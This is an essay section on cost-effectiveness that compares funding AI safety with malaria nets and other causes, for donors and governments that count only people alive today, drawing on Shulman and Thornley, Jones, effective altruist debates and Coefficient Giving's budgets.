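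Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay for a little more safety, or observe what people pay for smoke alarms and how much more employers pay for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, and two other federal agencies used about $12 million. Many economists use a round $10 million.

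The $10 million figure depends on what people can afford. Chevalier (2025) notes in *Existential AI risk* that European estimates are about half as large as American ones, roughly in line with the difference in GDP per person. A poor family in Nigeria could pay only a tiny fraction of $1,000 to avoid the same risk. The figure therefore measures what Americans will pay for their own safety, and it doesn't imply that an American's life matters more than a Nigerian child's.

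### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley apply the method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's 10% risk from AI over the next century with his 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, for a total of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. On these estimates, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

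They propose a package of measures against all three dangers, and most of the money is for pandemics.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other federal pandemic plans | $176 billion |
| A network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122 billion |
| A stronger Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
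| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| **Total** | **About $320 billion** |

Shulman and Thornley allow for a cost of up to $400 billion. They expect the package to lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points:

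**0.055% × 330 million Americans = 181,500 lives**

At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Agencies also count future benefits for less than present ones. If the government pays the whole cost now and gets the whole benefit in ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, which is still enough for the package to pass.

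The package also passes the cost-benefit test if only living people count. About 80% of the American life-years the package would save in 2035 belong to people already alive in 2025. Their share of the benefit is about $517 billion, which is still well above the cost.

Shulman and Thornley chose most of these inputs to be cautious. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the fall in risk. With that figure, the $11.8 million value and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. The government might instead value a year of healthy life at $100,000, roughly a common threshold in American medicine adjusted for decades of inflation and growth. On their cautious assumptions, the benefit is then $412 billion, only slightly more than the $400 billion cost they allow for. The part that goes to people already alive is about $330 billion, which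 is less than the cost.

The least certain input is again how much risk the money removes. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They consider a huge number of worlds that differ in whatever we are unsure about, and ask whether the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in every thousand. They find that plausible, and it may be, but a reduction of 0.1 points would remove about 5% of the total risk they assume for the decade, and 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter.

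They also don't estimate what the AI part achieves by itself. The pandemic measures would pass a cost-benefit test without it. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost. The AI part has to pass its own test, which is easy on the same cautious assumptions because it only has to lower the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points to be worth $10 billion. That is one part in 700 of the AI risk that Ord's figure implies for the decade.

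### Jones's spending rule

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of those at risk. He also makes a quick calculation that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the US GDP per person of about $85,000.

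That is the value of removing the whole risk, and money may remove only some of it. Jones's rule for the best level of spending takes this into account:

**spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption, so a value of $10 million becomes about 180, because the average American consumes $56,000 a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the rule gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

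In the full model, the effectiveness of spending changes as the amount rises. The baseline assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years' time, and that spending can eliminate at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the reducible part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. With no weight given to future generations, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

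The recommended share falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can eliminate only a fifth of the risk. It falls to 12.5% if spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk instead of 50%, because less money is then needed to remove most of that risk.

Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs, where the risk was very low, hardly any of it was avoidable, or money did little to reduce it. Cutting any one of these three inputs to a fifth of its baseline value is enough to reduce recommended spending to zero.

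#### One year's income or ten

Converting the 15.8% into a cost per life requires knowing what it is a share of, and Jones's March 2025 draft is inconsistent about this. He uses the country's total income over ten years as one unit when calculating how much risk the spending removes, but a single year's consumption as one unit when valuing a life at 180 units. Combining the two overvalues a life tenfold relative to the money spent.

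A simple check shows the mistake. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per American and lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million per life. Even the first dollars, which do somewhat better than the average, each buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. With consistent units, then, the baseline recommendation is to spend nothing. A rough recalculation gives the same recommendation in more than four-fifths of the simulations, instead of a third.

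Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, treats the baseline as 16% of one year's income of $86,000. This puts the cost at about $4 million per American life, which passes the test, but each dollar then has to remove ten times as much risk as Jones assumes. Jones used the same inputs and formula in his August 2025 slides, where he called $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. In the published chapter, he still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considers. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones, puts that at more than $310 billion.

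Large public spending could still be justified. If the other baseline inputs stay the same and the units are consistent, some spending is worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4%, and the AI researchers' median estimate was 5%. Jones's assumption about effectiveness is also very pessimistic for small budgets. On his curve, the first $10 billion removes about 0.01% of the risk. The usual guess is that each doubling of effort removes 5% of the risk, so a field that has already spent $10 billion would remove 5% by spending another $10 billion. The case for spending more depends on the same guess about tractability that the donor has to make.

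Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting on behalf of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if the risk couldn't be eliminated. Because this result measures how bad extinction would be, it puts an upper limit on what protection could be worth, but it doesn't show how much that protection would cost. The limit also varies a great deal with how much people value extra wealth and longer life. In earlier work on trading extinction risk for faster growth, Jones found that people might accept a 33% risk if they kept gaining from higher consumption, but 2% or less if those gains faded quickly. In the second case, they might still accept a risk of about 25% if AI also halved death rates.

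### What governments pay in practice

Chevalier agrees with Jones that society should invest much more in reducing the risk from AI, but doubts that governments will follow the standard test. The closest precedent is asteroid defense. By a generous estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion on finding and deflecting asteroids, including a 2022 mission that changed one's path. If this spending cut the chance of an impact that devastates the country by about one in 80,000 over ten years, the government paid roughly $750,000 per American life saved. Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million, after adjusting for people being ten years older when the danger comes.

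In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence, so lack of public support doesn't explain the gap. Chevalier suggests that people may find very small probabilities hard to judge, or may see extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths. Countries can also rely on others to pay. Most spend little or nothing on asteroid defence because American and European efforts protect them too.

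Government cost-benefit tests are harder to apply to AI safety. A country that slows its own AI companies gives up income immediately, and other countries may respond by taking more risks. Lashkari points out that most proposals for making AI safer also affect how fast it develops, so a government can't simply buy safety separately.

Shulman and Thornley's package would cost $2.2 million per American life saved if it lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and $440,000 if it lowered the risk by 0.5 points. It would fail the standard that Americans have applied to asteroids in the first case and pass in the second.

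### From American lives to everyone's

A donor who counts everyone alive today has to include people in other countries. If a catastrophe would kill 5 billion people and the package lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points, the package saves 5 million lives on average, at $80,000 each. If it lowers the probability by 0.5 points, it saves 25 million, at $16,000 each. The table shows the same conversion for Jones's baseline, assuming that only Americans pay and everyone in the world benefits.

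| Spending | Cost per American life | Cost per life worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley's package, 0.1 points | $2.2 million | $80,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley's package, 0.5 points | $440,000 | $16,000 |
| Jones's baseline, 15.8% of ten years' income | $40 million | $1.7 million |
| Jones's baseline, 15.8% of one year's income | $4 million | $170,000 |
| Malaria nets | No Americans saved | $5,500 |

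The package costs much less than $10 million per life saved, but more than nets do. Even at $16,000 per life, spending $1 million on the package would save about 60 people, while spending it on nets would save about 180. The gap nearly disappears for the strict donor who gives at GiveWell's funding threshold, where saving a life costs almost $19,000.

None of these rows shows the cost per life saved of AI safety alone. The package's $80,000 is an average, and AI safety makes up about 3% of the spending. If AI safety spending reduces risk in proportion to its cost, it also saves a life for $80,000. But AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Shulman and Thornley's figures. If AI safety spending also produces more than half of the 0.1-point reduction, its $10 billion saves about 2.8 million people at $3,600 each, which is cheaper than nets. To do that, it would have to remove about 5%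 of the decade's AI risk.

#### Why the two thresholds differ

A project passes the government's test if it costs less than $10 million per American life saved. There are about 24 people in the world for every American, so a project that protects everyone equally can pass while costing as much as $410,000 per life saved worldwide. A donor who applied that standard would be willing to spend $410,000 to save one person, though the same money could save about 75 people through bed nets.

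*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) started a discussion of Jones's paper. One commenter objected that GiveWell's charities save lives for about 1/2,000 of the $10 million standard. That overstates the difference because it compares the cost of saving an American with the cost of saving a person in any country. Impatient_Longtermist accepted the objection but replied that Jones was trying to persuade policymakers, who normally count their own citizens and look only a couple of decades ahead.

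Suppose, as in the doubling model, that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone soon and each doubling of effort removes 5% of that risk. The next dollar for AI safety then saves lives more cheaply than bed nets until total spending reaches about $33 billion. It passes the American government's test until the total reaches about $2.5 trillion. Between those two amounts, a government that looks after its own citizens should spend more on AI safety, while a donor who can help anyone should buy nets.

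A US agency considering $1 billion for AI safety compares it with road improvements or pollution rules that might save an American for several million dollars. It leaves out bed nets in Nigeria because they save no Americans. Shulman and Thornley think there is a case for counting foreign lives too, and note that the Biden administration already counted harm to foreigners when estimating the cost of carbon emissions. Counting foreigners would strengthen the case for their proposed package, but it would strengthen the case for nets far more. If every life were worth $10 million, nets would return about 1,800 times their cost.

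### Asking governments to pay

A donor can buy malaria nets and still want the government to spend more on AI safety. Voting for a candidate who supports that spending, or writing to a legislator, takes nothing away from malaria programmes. Shulman and Thornley argue that even longtermists should press governments for policies that pass ordinary cost-benefit tests, because these policies benefit taxpayers and voters could accept them. Most voters would not support extreme sacrifices for future generations.

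A donation could also pay for this kind of persuasion, and might do far more good that way than if it paid for research. Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a group trying to win $1 billion of public money for work as cost-effective as Shulman and Thornley's package. At $80,000 per life, the $1 billion saves 12,500 people. If the government takes the money from safety programmes that save one American per $10 million, about 100 people die as a result. To match the 180 people that nets would save, the donation has to raise the group's chance of success by about one in 70. At $16,000 per life, an increase of one in 350 is enough.

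Donors can also lobby for malaria spending, so a fair comparison has to count political influence for both causes. Another $1 billion of public money for nets, at $5,500 per life, would save about 180,000 people. A $1 million campaign for that money would have to raise the chance of getting it by only 0.1 percentage points to save as many people as spending the $1 million directly on nets. AI safety might still save more lives per dollar if its campaign is more likely to succeed, perhaps because voters would be paying for their own protection, or if its research saves lives for hundreds of dollars each instead of tens of thousands.

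The budget the money comes from also matters. If the government took its $1 billion for AI safety from malaria aid, the world would lose about 180,000 lives and gain 62,500, using the more favourable cost of $16,000 per life saved.

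## Should donors focused on present people fund AI safety?

Governments can justify spending on AI safety by the lives it could save among their own citizens. In 2022 several effective altruists suggested using the same kind of argument with everyone, without mentioning future generations. Others doubted that the case for donating was strong enough without counting future people, and effective altruists still disagree about this.

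### The 2022 exchange

In *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”* (2022), the AI researcher Neel Nanda argued that two claims justify most of what effective altruists do about extinction: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. Nanda, who had recently joined Anthropic, put the AI figure at 10–20% himself. He was vaguely sympathetic to person-affecting views and gave distant future people much less weight than people alive today, but he didn't think this changed what he should work on.

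Two months later the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). He saw little point in starting with the moral status of people in the year 30,000 when AI might kill the reader and everyone the reader knows. He thought longtermists and thoughtful near-termists would rarely choose differently in practice. A one in a million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth about 7,000 present lives, which would cost $30 million to save through GiveWell's charities. A near-termist should therefore prefer to spend $30 million on preventing an apocalypse if that would reduce the risk by more than one in a million, and Alexander thought it would probably reduce it by much more.

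Eli Lifland, whose rough estimate of $375 per life came out of this exchange, replied that this wasn't obvious. People were then discussing a fund that would pay up to $1 billion to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. Alexander's break-even price for the same reduction is only three times as high, which is a small difference between such rough guesses. Lifland's estimate implies that $30 million would lower the risk by about ten in a million, which supports Alexander's view, but Lifland thought such figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

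He also thought it was somewhat dishonest to tell people that AI risk should be their top priority whatever they think about future generations. This mattered most to him when the listener might change careers because of it. He suggested starting with the danger and then saying plainly that the long future is part of the reason to prioritize AI risk.

Alexander answered that he didn't put much weight on such calculations. He based his own view on the belief that human extinction would be especially bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. That belief gives the future some weight, so a donor who counts only present lives can't rely on it.

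The philosopher William MacAskill, commenting on Alexander's post, worried that near-termists and longtermists might agree only temporarily. If AI progress slowed, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives might leave. If they decided that AI would probably bring them enormous benefits, they might want to speed it up. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a donor could want this without making any mistake, since delay loses present lives unless it makes AI safer. A reader replied to MacAskill that nobody will work on AI risk without accepting the arguments about AI, so starting with longtermism only adds a second argument for people to accept.

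### Giving to AI safety because the danger is high and near

If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a few years, even a very small reduction in that risk is worth a great deal. Nets save a life for $5,500, so $1 billion of safety work saves more people than the same money spent on nets if it removes more than about 1/4,500 of the risk. At Nanda's minimum of 1%, the threshold is about 1/450. The journalist Matt Yglesias likewise thought, in *What's long-term about “longtermism”?* (2022), that reducing existential risk seems important even without any big philosophical ideas.

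Nanda thought a 1% chance of extinction from AI was reason enough to act when fewer than 500 people were working on the problem. One of his readers disagreed, because a donor also needs a good plan for reducing that risk. Many people in the field doubt that all safety research helps, and some think careless work makes matters worse. The reader added that the argument won't persuade someone who already works on another important and neglected problem, such as factory farming.

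Giving to AI safety can be worthwhile even if no one is likely to solve the problem. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), one donor's account, puts the risk at around 50% and finds no plan that looks likely to work. But at that level of risk, $1 billion given to AI safety would do as much good as $1 billion spent on bed nets if it removed one part in 23,000 of the risk, which is far less than a solution. It would do less good than nets only if the money had practically no effect, or did about as much harm as good.

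In a 2026 discussion of effective altruism's future, one participant argued that AI safety should be the top priority only for people whose beliefs about AI risk fall in a middle range. If the danger is slight, other causes save more people, and if disaster is nearly certain whatever anyone does, improving the lives of people alive now is at least as good a use of money.

### Public money for AI safety, private money for health

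Others think that society should spend much more on AI safety, but that a near-termist's next dollar probably does more good in health. In a comment on Lifland's post, apparently Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours objected that later money will achieve far less than the first billion dollars, so a near-termist could easily find the Against Malaria Foundation cheaper per life. He thought a donor probably has to value future generations at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one to make existential risk the top priority.

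Luke Muehlhauser, who makes AI grants at what is now Coefficient Giving, was more concerned about tractability, which he thought was substantially lower than Lifland had assumed, given the projects donors could actually fund. Valuing future people might therefore be necessary for AI safety to beat bed nets, though perhaps not for it to pass a government's cost-benefit test. He gave no number, so it isn't clear whether he had in mind the 15-fold drop in tractability that would make nets cheaper.

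Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation Good Ventures provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, remarked that AI safety being only 4 to 20 times better without counting future people didn't seem "like a slam dunk argument". A global health programme that was reliably four times as good as bed nets would be exceptional. But Moskovitz's doubt makes sense because AI safety's estimated advantage depends on a guess about tractability. If that guess is ten times too high, an estimated advantage of 20 times shrinks to two, and with an estimate of four times, global health spending is actually 2.5 times as good as AI safety.

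AI safety has much more money than it did in 2022. The earlier estimate implies that spending outside AI companies totaled about $0.9 billion by the end of 2022. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety this year, which should bring the total close to $3 billion once grantees have spent it. In the doubling model, saving the next life would then cost about three times as much as in 2022.

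Many informed people also think the danger is now greater and closer. Compared with Lifland's 10% risk over a century, a 10% risk within five years halves the cost per present life saved, and a 25% risk over the same five years cuts it by four-fifths. AI safety is roughly as good a buy as it was in 2022 for a donor whose estimate of the risk has risen this much, but if the donor's estimate hasn't changed, Todd's argument is about three times as strong.

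In 2022, Lifland described Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, and others as sceptical about tractability. In *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger writes that he at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and that people who expected rapid progress have predicted it much better than he did. He also reports that more capable AI systems have made safety experiments more useful. By early 2025, technical research lacked money and people more than it lacked promising directions. This is some evidence against Muehlhauser's pessimism, although it comes from a funder judging its own field and doesn't show how much the experiments lower the risk.

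### Putting animals first

A near-termist who counts animals might fund animal welfare before either AI safety or bed nets. In Lifland's comparison, saving the equivalent of one human life through animal welfare work costs about $450, nearly the same as through AI safety. This assumes that a chicken matters in proportion to its number of neurons. One commenter thought that assumption far too pessimistic, arguing that chickens respond to suffering on farms much as humans would. The commenter suggested that work against factory farming might be 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as work on existential risk.

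Another commenter had estimated that campaigns for better treatment of chickens do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities if a chicken counts for twice as much as a human. The commenter acknowledged that most people would reject that weight. But if the benefit is proportional to the weight, the campaigns still match GiveWell's charities when a chicken counts for 1/5,000 as much as a human, and they match AI safety work that does 15 times as much good per dollar as nets when a chicken counts for about 1/330 as much.

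Counting animals can also lower the value of preventing an AI catastrophe, because human extinction would end factory farming. Someone who thinks the suffering on farms outweighs the good in human lives could conclude that preventing extinction does harm. Alexander mentioned this among many awkward questions that anyone making a purely near-termist calculation would have to answer.

The argument for putting animals first doesn't work for a donor who counts only those alive today, even one who cares a great deal about chickens. Farmed chickens live for between 40 days and about two years. When a company promises to stop using cages, farms usually leave their current hens where they are and put a later flock into a different system, so almost none of the animals that benefit have hatched when the donor gives. Campaigns to reduce meat eating mostly prevent future animals from existing, which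 has no value on this view. To put animals first, a near-termist has to count at least those that will live in the next few years.

### Dividing the money

A donor who can't decide between these causes could give to several. Coefficient Giving does this on a large scale, with separate budgets for what it calls worldviews. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four of them:

- **Global health and wellbeing**, with an emphasis on measurable benefits, often for the world's poorest people.
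- **Global catastrophic risk**, which covers unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm.
- **Scientific and technological progress**, because its benefits build on one another.
- **An animal-inclusive view**, which extends concern beyond humans.

Coefficient Giving divides its money among worldviews according to how credible it finds each one, without converting all the benefits into a single unit. It thinks there may be no neutral way to compare a year of human health with less suffering for hens or a safer distant future. It accepts that this won't do the most good by any single standard. Large budgets also run into diminishing returns, and a grantmaker that already works in several fields can move quickly when its views change.

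The objection is that splitting wastes money if one cause is much better. Coefficient Giving concedes that philanthropists have less reason than investors to hedge, because philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy. The strict donor has already decided whose lives count, so the main reason for separate budgets doesn't apply. A gift of $1 million is also too small to use up the best opportunities in either field. If this donor wants to save as many people as possible on average, the whole sum should go to whichever cause has the higher expected value, and only some form of caution would justify a split.

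The philosopher Richard Chappell (2024), in *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking*, supports diversification but doubts that the usual worldview categories can justify large grants to health charities. Near-termists who count animals would prefer to fund animal welfare, while longtermists would prefer to fund work on existential risk. That leaves only near-termists who ignore animals to favour health, and the strict donor's question is whether they should.

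#### What Coefficient Giving funds now

Coefficient Giving is increasing its budgets for all these causes. The table shows the latest totals it has announced.

| Purpose | Latest total | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's recommendations | $1 billion for 2026 | $175 million in the original plan for 2026 |
| AI safety | On track for over $1 billion in 2026 | $351 million in 2025, $168 million in 2024 |
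| Biosecurity | Over $150 million so far in 2026 | $65 million in 2025, $30 million in 2024 |
| Health and wellbeing in a world transformed by AI | $10 million to $30 million | New in 2026 |

Coefficient Giving says its spending on farm animals is also growing significantly. Because it funds GiveWell and AI safety from separate budgets, it doesn't have to decide how they compare for people alive today. Their similar totals therefore don't mean that it considers them equally good for those people.

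*Eric Dalva's quick takes* called the GiveWell increase a mistake. Dalva expected donations to AI, biosecurity, American democracy and some new technologies to achieve more over ten years. Others replied that Coefficient Giving had much more money to give away than the increase and that Moskovitz had confirmed increases in every category. Dalva then became much less opposed to the GiveWell increase. But Berger wrote in March that some decisions between worldviews remained zero-sum, so the budgets still compete to some extent.

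In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (July 2026), Coefficient Giving says it is giving more mainly because of the money it expects Good Ventures and other donors to have later. Lives are cheaper to save now than they will be when more funders are paying for similar programmes, and charities need time to expand. Coefficient Giving describes the $1 billion as a one-off surge and warns that the later money might never arrive.

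Its second reason is that if transformative AI goes safely, it could make the world so much richer that poor countries need less aid, which favours spending a fixed health budget sooner. This reasoning doesn't depend on future generations. It also doesn't favour health over AI safety, because it only concerns when to spend money already set aside for health.

Coefficient Giving has halved its standard for health grants so that it can spend more. It now requires grants to save a year of healthy life for about $100, which it thinks corresponds to 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell's own threshold is 6 times. If GiveWell also lowered its threshold to 4.5, a net campaign that just met it would cost roughly $14,000 per life saved, or about $25,000 for the strict donor after the adjustments for unborn children and AI. It would then be easier for AI safety to outperform health aid.

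The smallest programme in the table aims to prepare health work for AI. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* seeks projects that would still matter if AI compressed decades of medical progress into a few years. Treatments might then be easy to discover but still slow to test, approve and deliver in poor countries. Possible projects include clinical trial networks, faster regulators, and research into whether funders should value health more highly relative to income. The programme also covers the risk that AI destroys jobs that developing countries depend on. It excludes extinction and other catastrophes, which a different fund handles.

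A donor who expects AI to go well could find these projects attractive because they would help a cure reach children sooner. But the projects are new, and nobody has measured their cost per life saved. They have much of the uncertainty of AI safety and the smaller scale of health aid, and they would save nobody if AI killed everyone first.

### What individual donors have decided

Jeff Kaufman's family had given away half its income since 2014, and in 2025 it drew on savings to give 81%. Kaufman (2026) explains in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* that the next few years look critical for preventing a disaster. He estimates a 55% chance that AI or something else will have changed the world substantially by 2028, including about 10% for futures so bad that he and his readers are dead.

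Kaufman argues that savings will matter little if AI kills people or makes them all rich. They are useful mainly if AI turns out not to be a big deal, which he thinks is increasingly unlikely. None of this depends on concern for future generations. But the argument only supports giving soon, and a donor could accept it and give everything to bed nets. Kaufman's choice of cause depends on a separate judgement that this is a critical period in which people can still affect how AI turns out. He works on early detection of engineered pandemics, which AI could make easier to cause, and has recently given to political candidates.

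*Where I Am Donating in 2025* supports a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until someone can show that it is safe, and favours funding policy and advocacy because technical research gets far more money. The writer also considered funding work to make AI good for animals, reasoning that even if there is an 80% chance that AI that serves humans will treat animals well, the other 20% is a serious risk, and efforts to reduce it receive much less than a fifth of what AI safety does. The writer chose advocacy because it was at least as neglected and because a pause would also leave more time to help animals.

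The writer's fear of extinction would be enough to motivate someone who counts only present people. The writer's concern for animals is mostly about animals that don't exist yet. The plan is harder to defend if only present people count, because a long pause would lead to the deaths of people alive today if Bostrom is right about what AI could do for medicine.

A GiveWell employee described a third pattern of giving in a 2026 discussion about health funding. The employee gives mostly to animal welfare and to reducing catastrophic risks, with about a fifth going to an organisation that starts new charities. Growing worry about transformative AI had made the employee more interested in donations that help people quickly. That preference doesn't depend on counting future people, although concern for either present or future people could motivate the gifts to reduce catastrophic risks.

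### How the answer depends on who is asking

#### A small donor

Coefficient Giving thinks it can make sense for smaller donors to concentrate on one area. Donors who choose AI safety have to consider what Coefficient Giving will do with its own money. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* notes that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much as almost any other funder in the field. A gift to a project it was about to fund mostly frees up its money for something else, as with gifts to GiveWell's charities.

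Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is now staff time, so small donors can add most by finding good projects that its staff haven't had time to examine. Small donors also have an advantage in politics, because where the law caps donations, a campaign needs many donors and one foundation can't replace them. But political work is hard to judge from outside, and AI safety has no equivalent of GiveWell's list of top charities. According to a reply to Trazzi's question about this, Longview Philanthropy advises people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, which would include the donor with $1 million.

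Health donors face a similar question now that Coefficient Giving pays for so much of GiveWell's work. The head of a charity that GiveWell has funded argued that some money should go to smaller organisations still trying out new ideas. Another participant thought other donors could fund those organisations this year and return to GiveWell later. A GiveWell employee replied that people had already underestimated how much GiveWell could use. Many had expected it to stop at $500 million or $600 million this year, and its plans roughly doubled when more money arrived.

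#### A large foundation

A foundation with billions to spend can't put everything into the best current opportunity, because its own grants would use that opportunity up. In the doubling model, someone who accepts a 5% risk within five years, and that each doubling of spending cuts that risk by 5%, should prefer AI safety to nets at $9,500 per life until total spending reaches about $270 billion. With a 0.4% risk in 30 years and a 1% reduction per doubling, the limit is about $3.3 billion, and the field's spending may already be close to that. A foundation that is unsure which assumptions are right has good reason to fund both AI safety and nets.

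In 2026, people argued about how quickly the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, should give away the $25 billion it had committed. One critic said it could responsibly give at least $2 billion to $3 billion at once by meeting the funding needs of GiveWell and GiveDirectly. The critic was willing to bet that health charities could use close to $50 billion a year if the foundation accepted spending $10,000 to save a life instead of $5,000.

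Someone else doubted that so many well-checked projects existed at that price. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving took years to learn how to give away $1 billion a year, and a foundation without that experience might not know which experts to hire. A sudden large increase in funding would also attract fraud and poor research, particularly in AI safety. The critic agreed about AI safety but thought global health had mature ways of checking results. The critic considered waste below 10% acceptable there, because too many people would die if donors waited until it was 0.1%.

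The critic's case doesn't rely on future people. If AI soon solves everything, the foundation will have less need of its money later, and if AI kills everyone, grants made now will at least have helped people before then. This argument supports giving quickly to health programmes that are ready to use the money. It doesn't show that a health grant would save more people than an equally prompt AI safety grant, if the foundation could find a good enough AI safety grant to make.

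#### Someone trying to persuade a government

Public spending on AI safety is easier to justify by its benefits to present people than private donations are. Todd and Muehlhauser doubted that AI safety beats bed nets for present people, but Todd still thought the US government should spend more on existential risk just to protect its own citizens, and Muehlhauser thought the work might pass official cost-benefit tests. An advocate can honestly make that case for public money without mentioning future generations, but would mislead private donors by claiming it shows where their next dollar saves the most lives.

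#### Someone choosing a career

Lifland thought the case for recommending AI safety careers to individuals might depend on counting future people. Yglesias expected the returns to each additional typical person's efforts to fall very fast. People differ more in what they can contribute than in what their dollars can, so the average return is a poor guide to what any particular person would achieve. Kaufman left a large technology company in 2022 and now gives a larger share of a much smaller income. He thinks the change was well worth it because many projects mainly need dedicated people to start them.

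Coefficient Giving also reports that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. But one participant in the discussion of effective altruism's future called AI safety jobs extremely competitive and saw little value in applying for them. Both could be right if the field is short of founders and experienced managers but has plenty of applicants for junior posts. Consistent with that explanation, Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and is looking for more people who could start ambitious projects.

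Timing also matters, judging by the 3.6 working years in the student's calculator. Another participant in the discussion of effective altruism's future said that many people in global health agree that AI is the most important issue of our time, but have spent years building skills and contacts elsewhere and don't plan to start again. If a malaria specialist needs four years to retrain and transformative AI arrives in three, switching fields would save nobody, while continuing to work on malaria could still protect children in each of those years.
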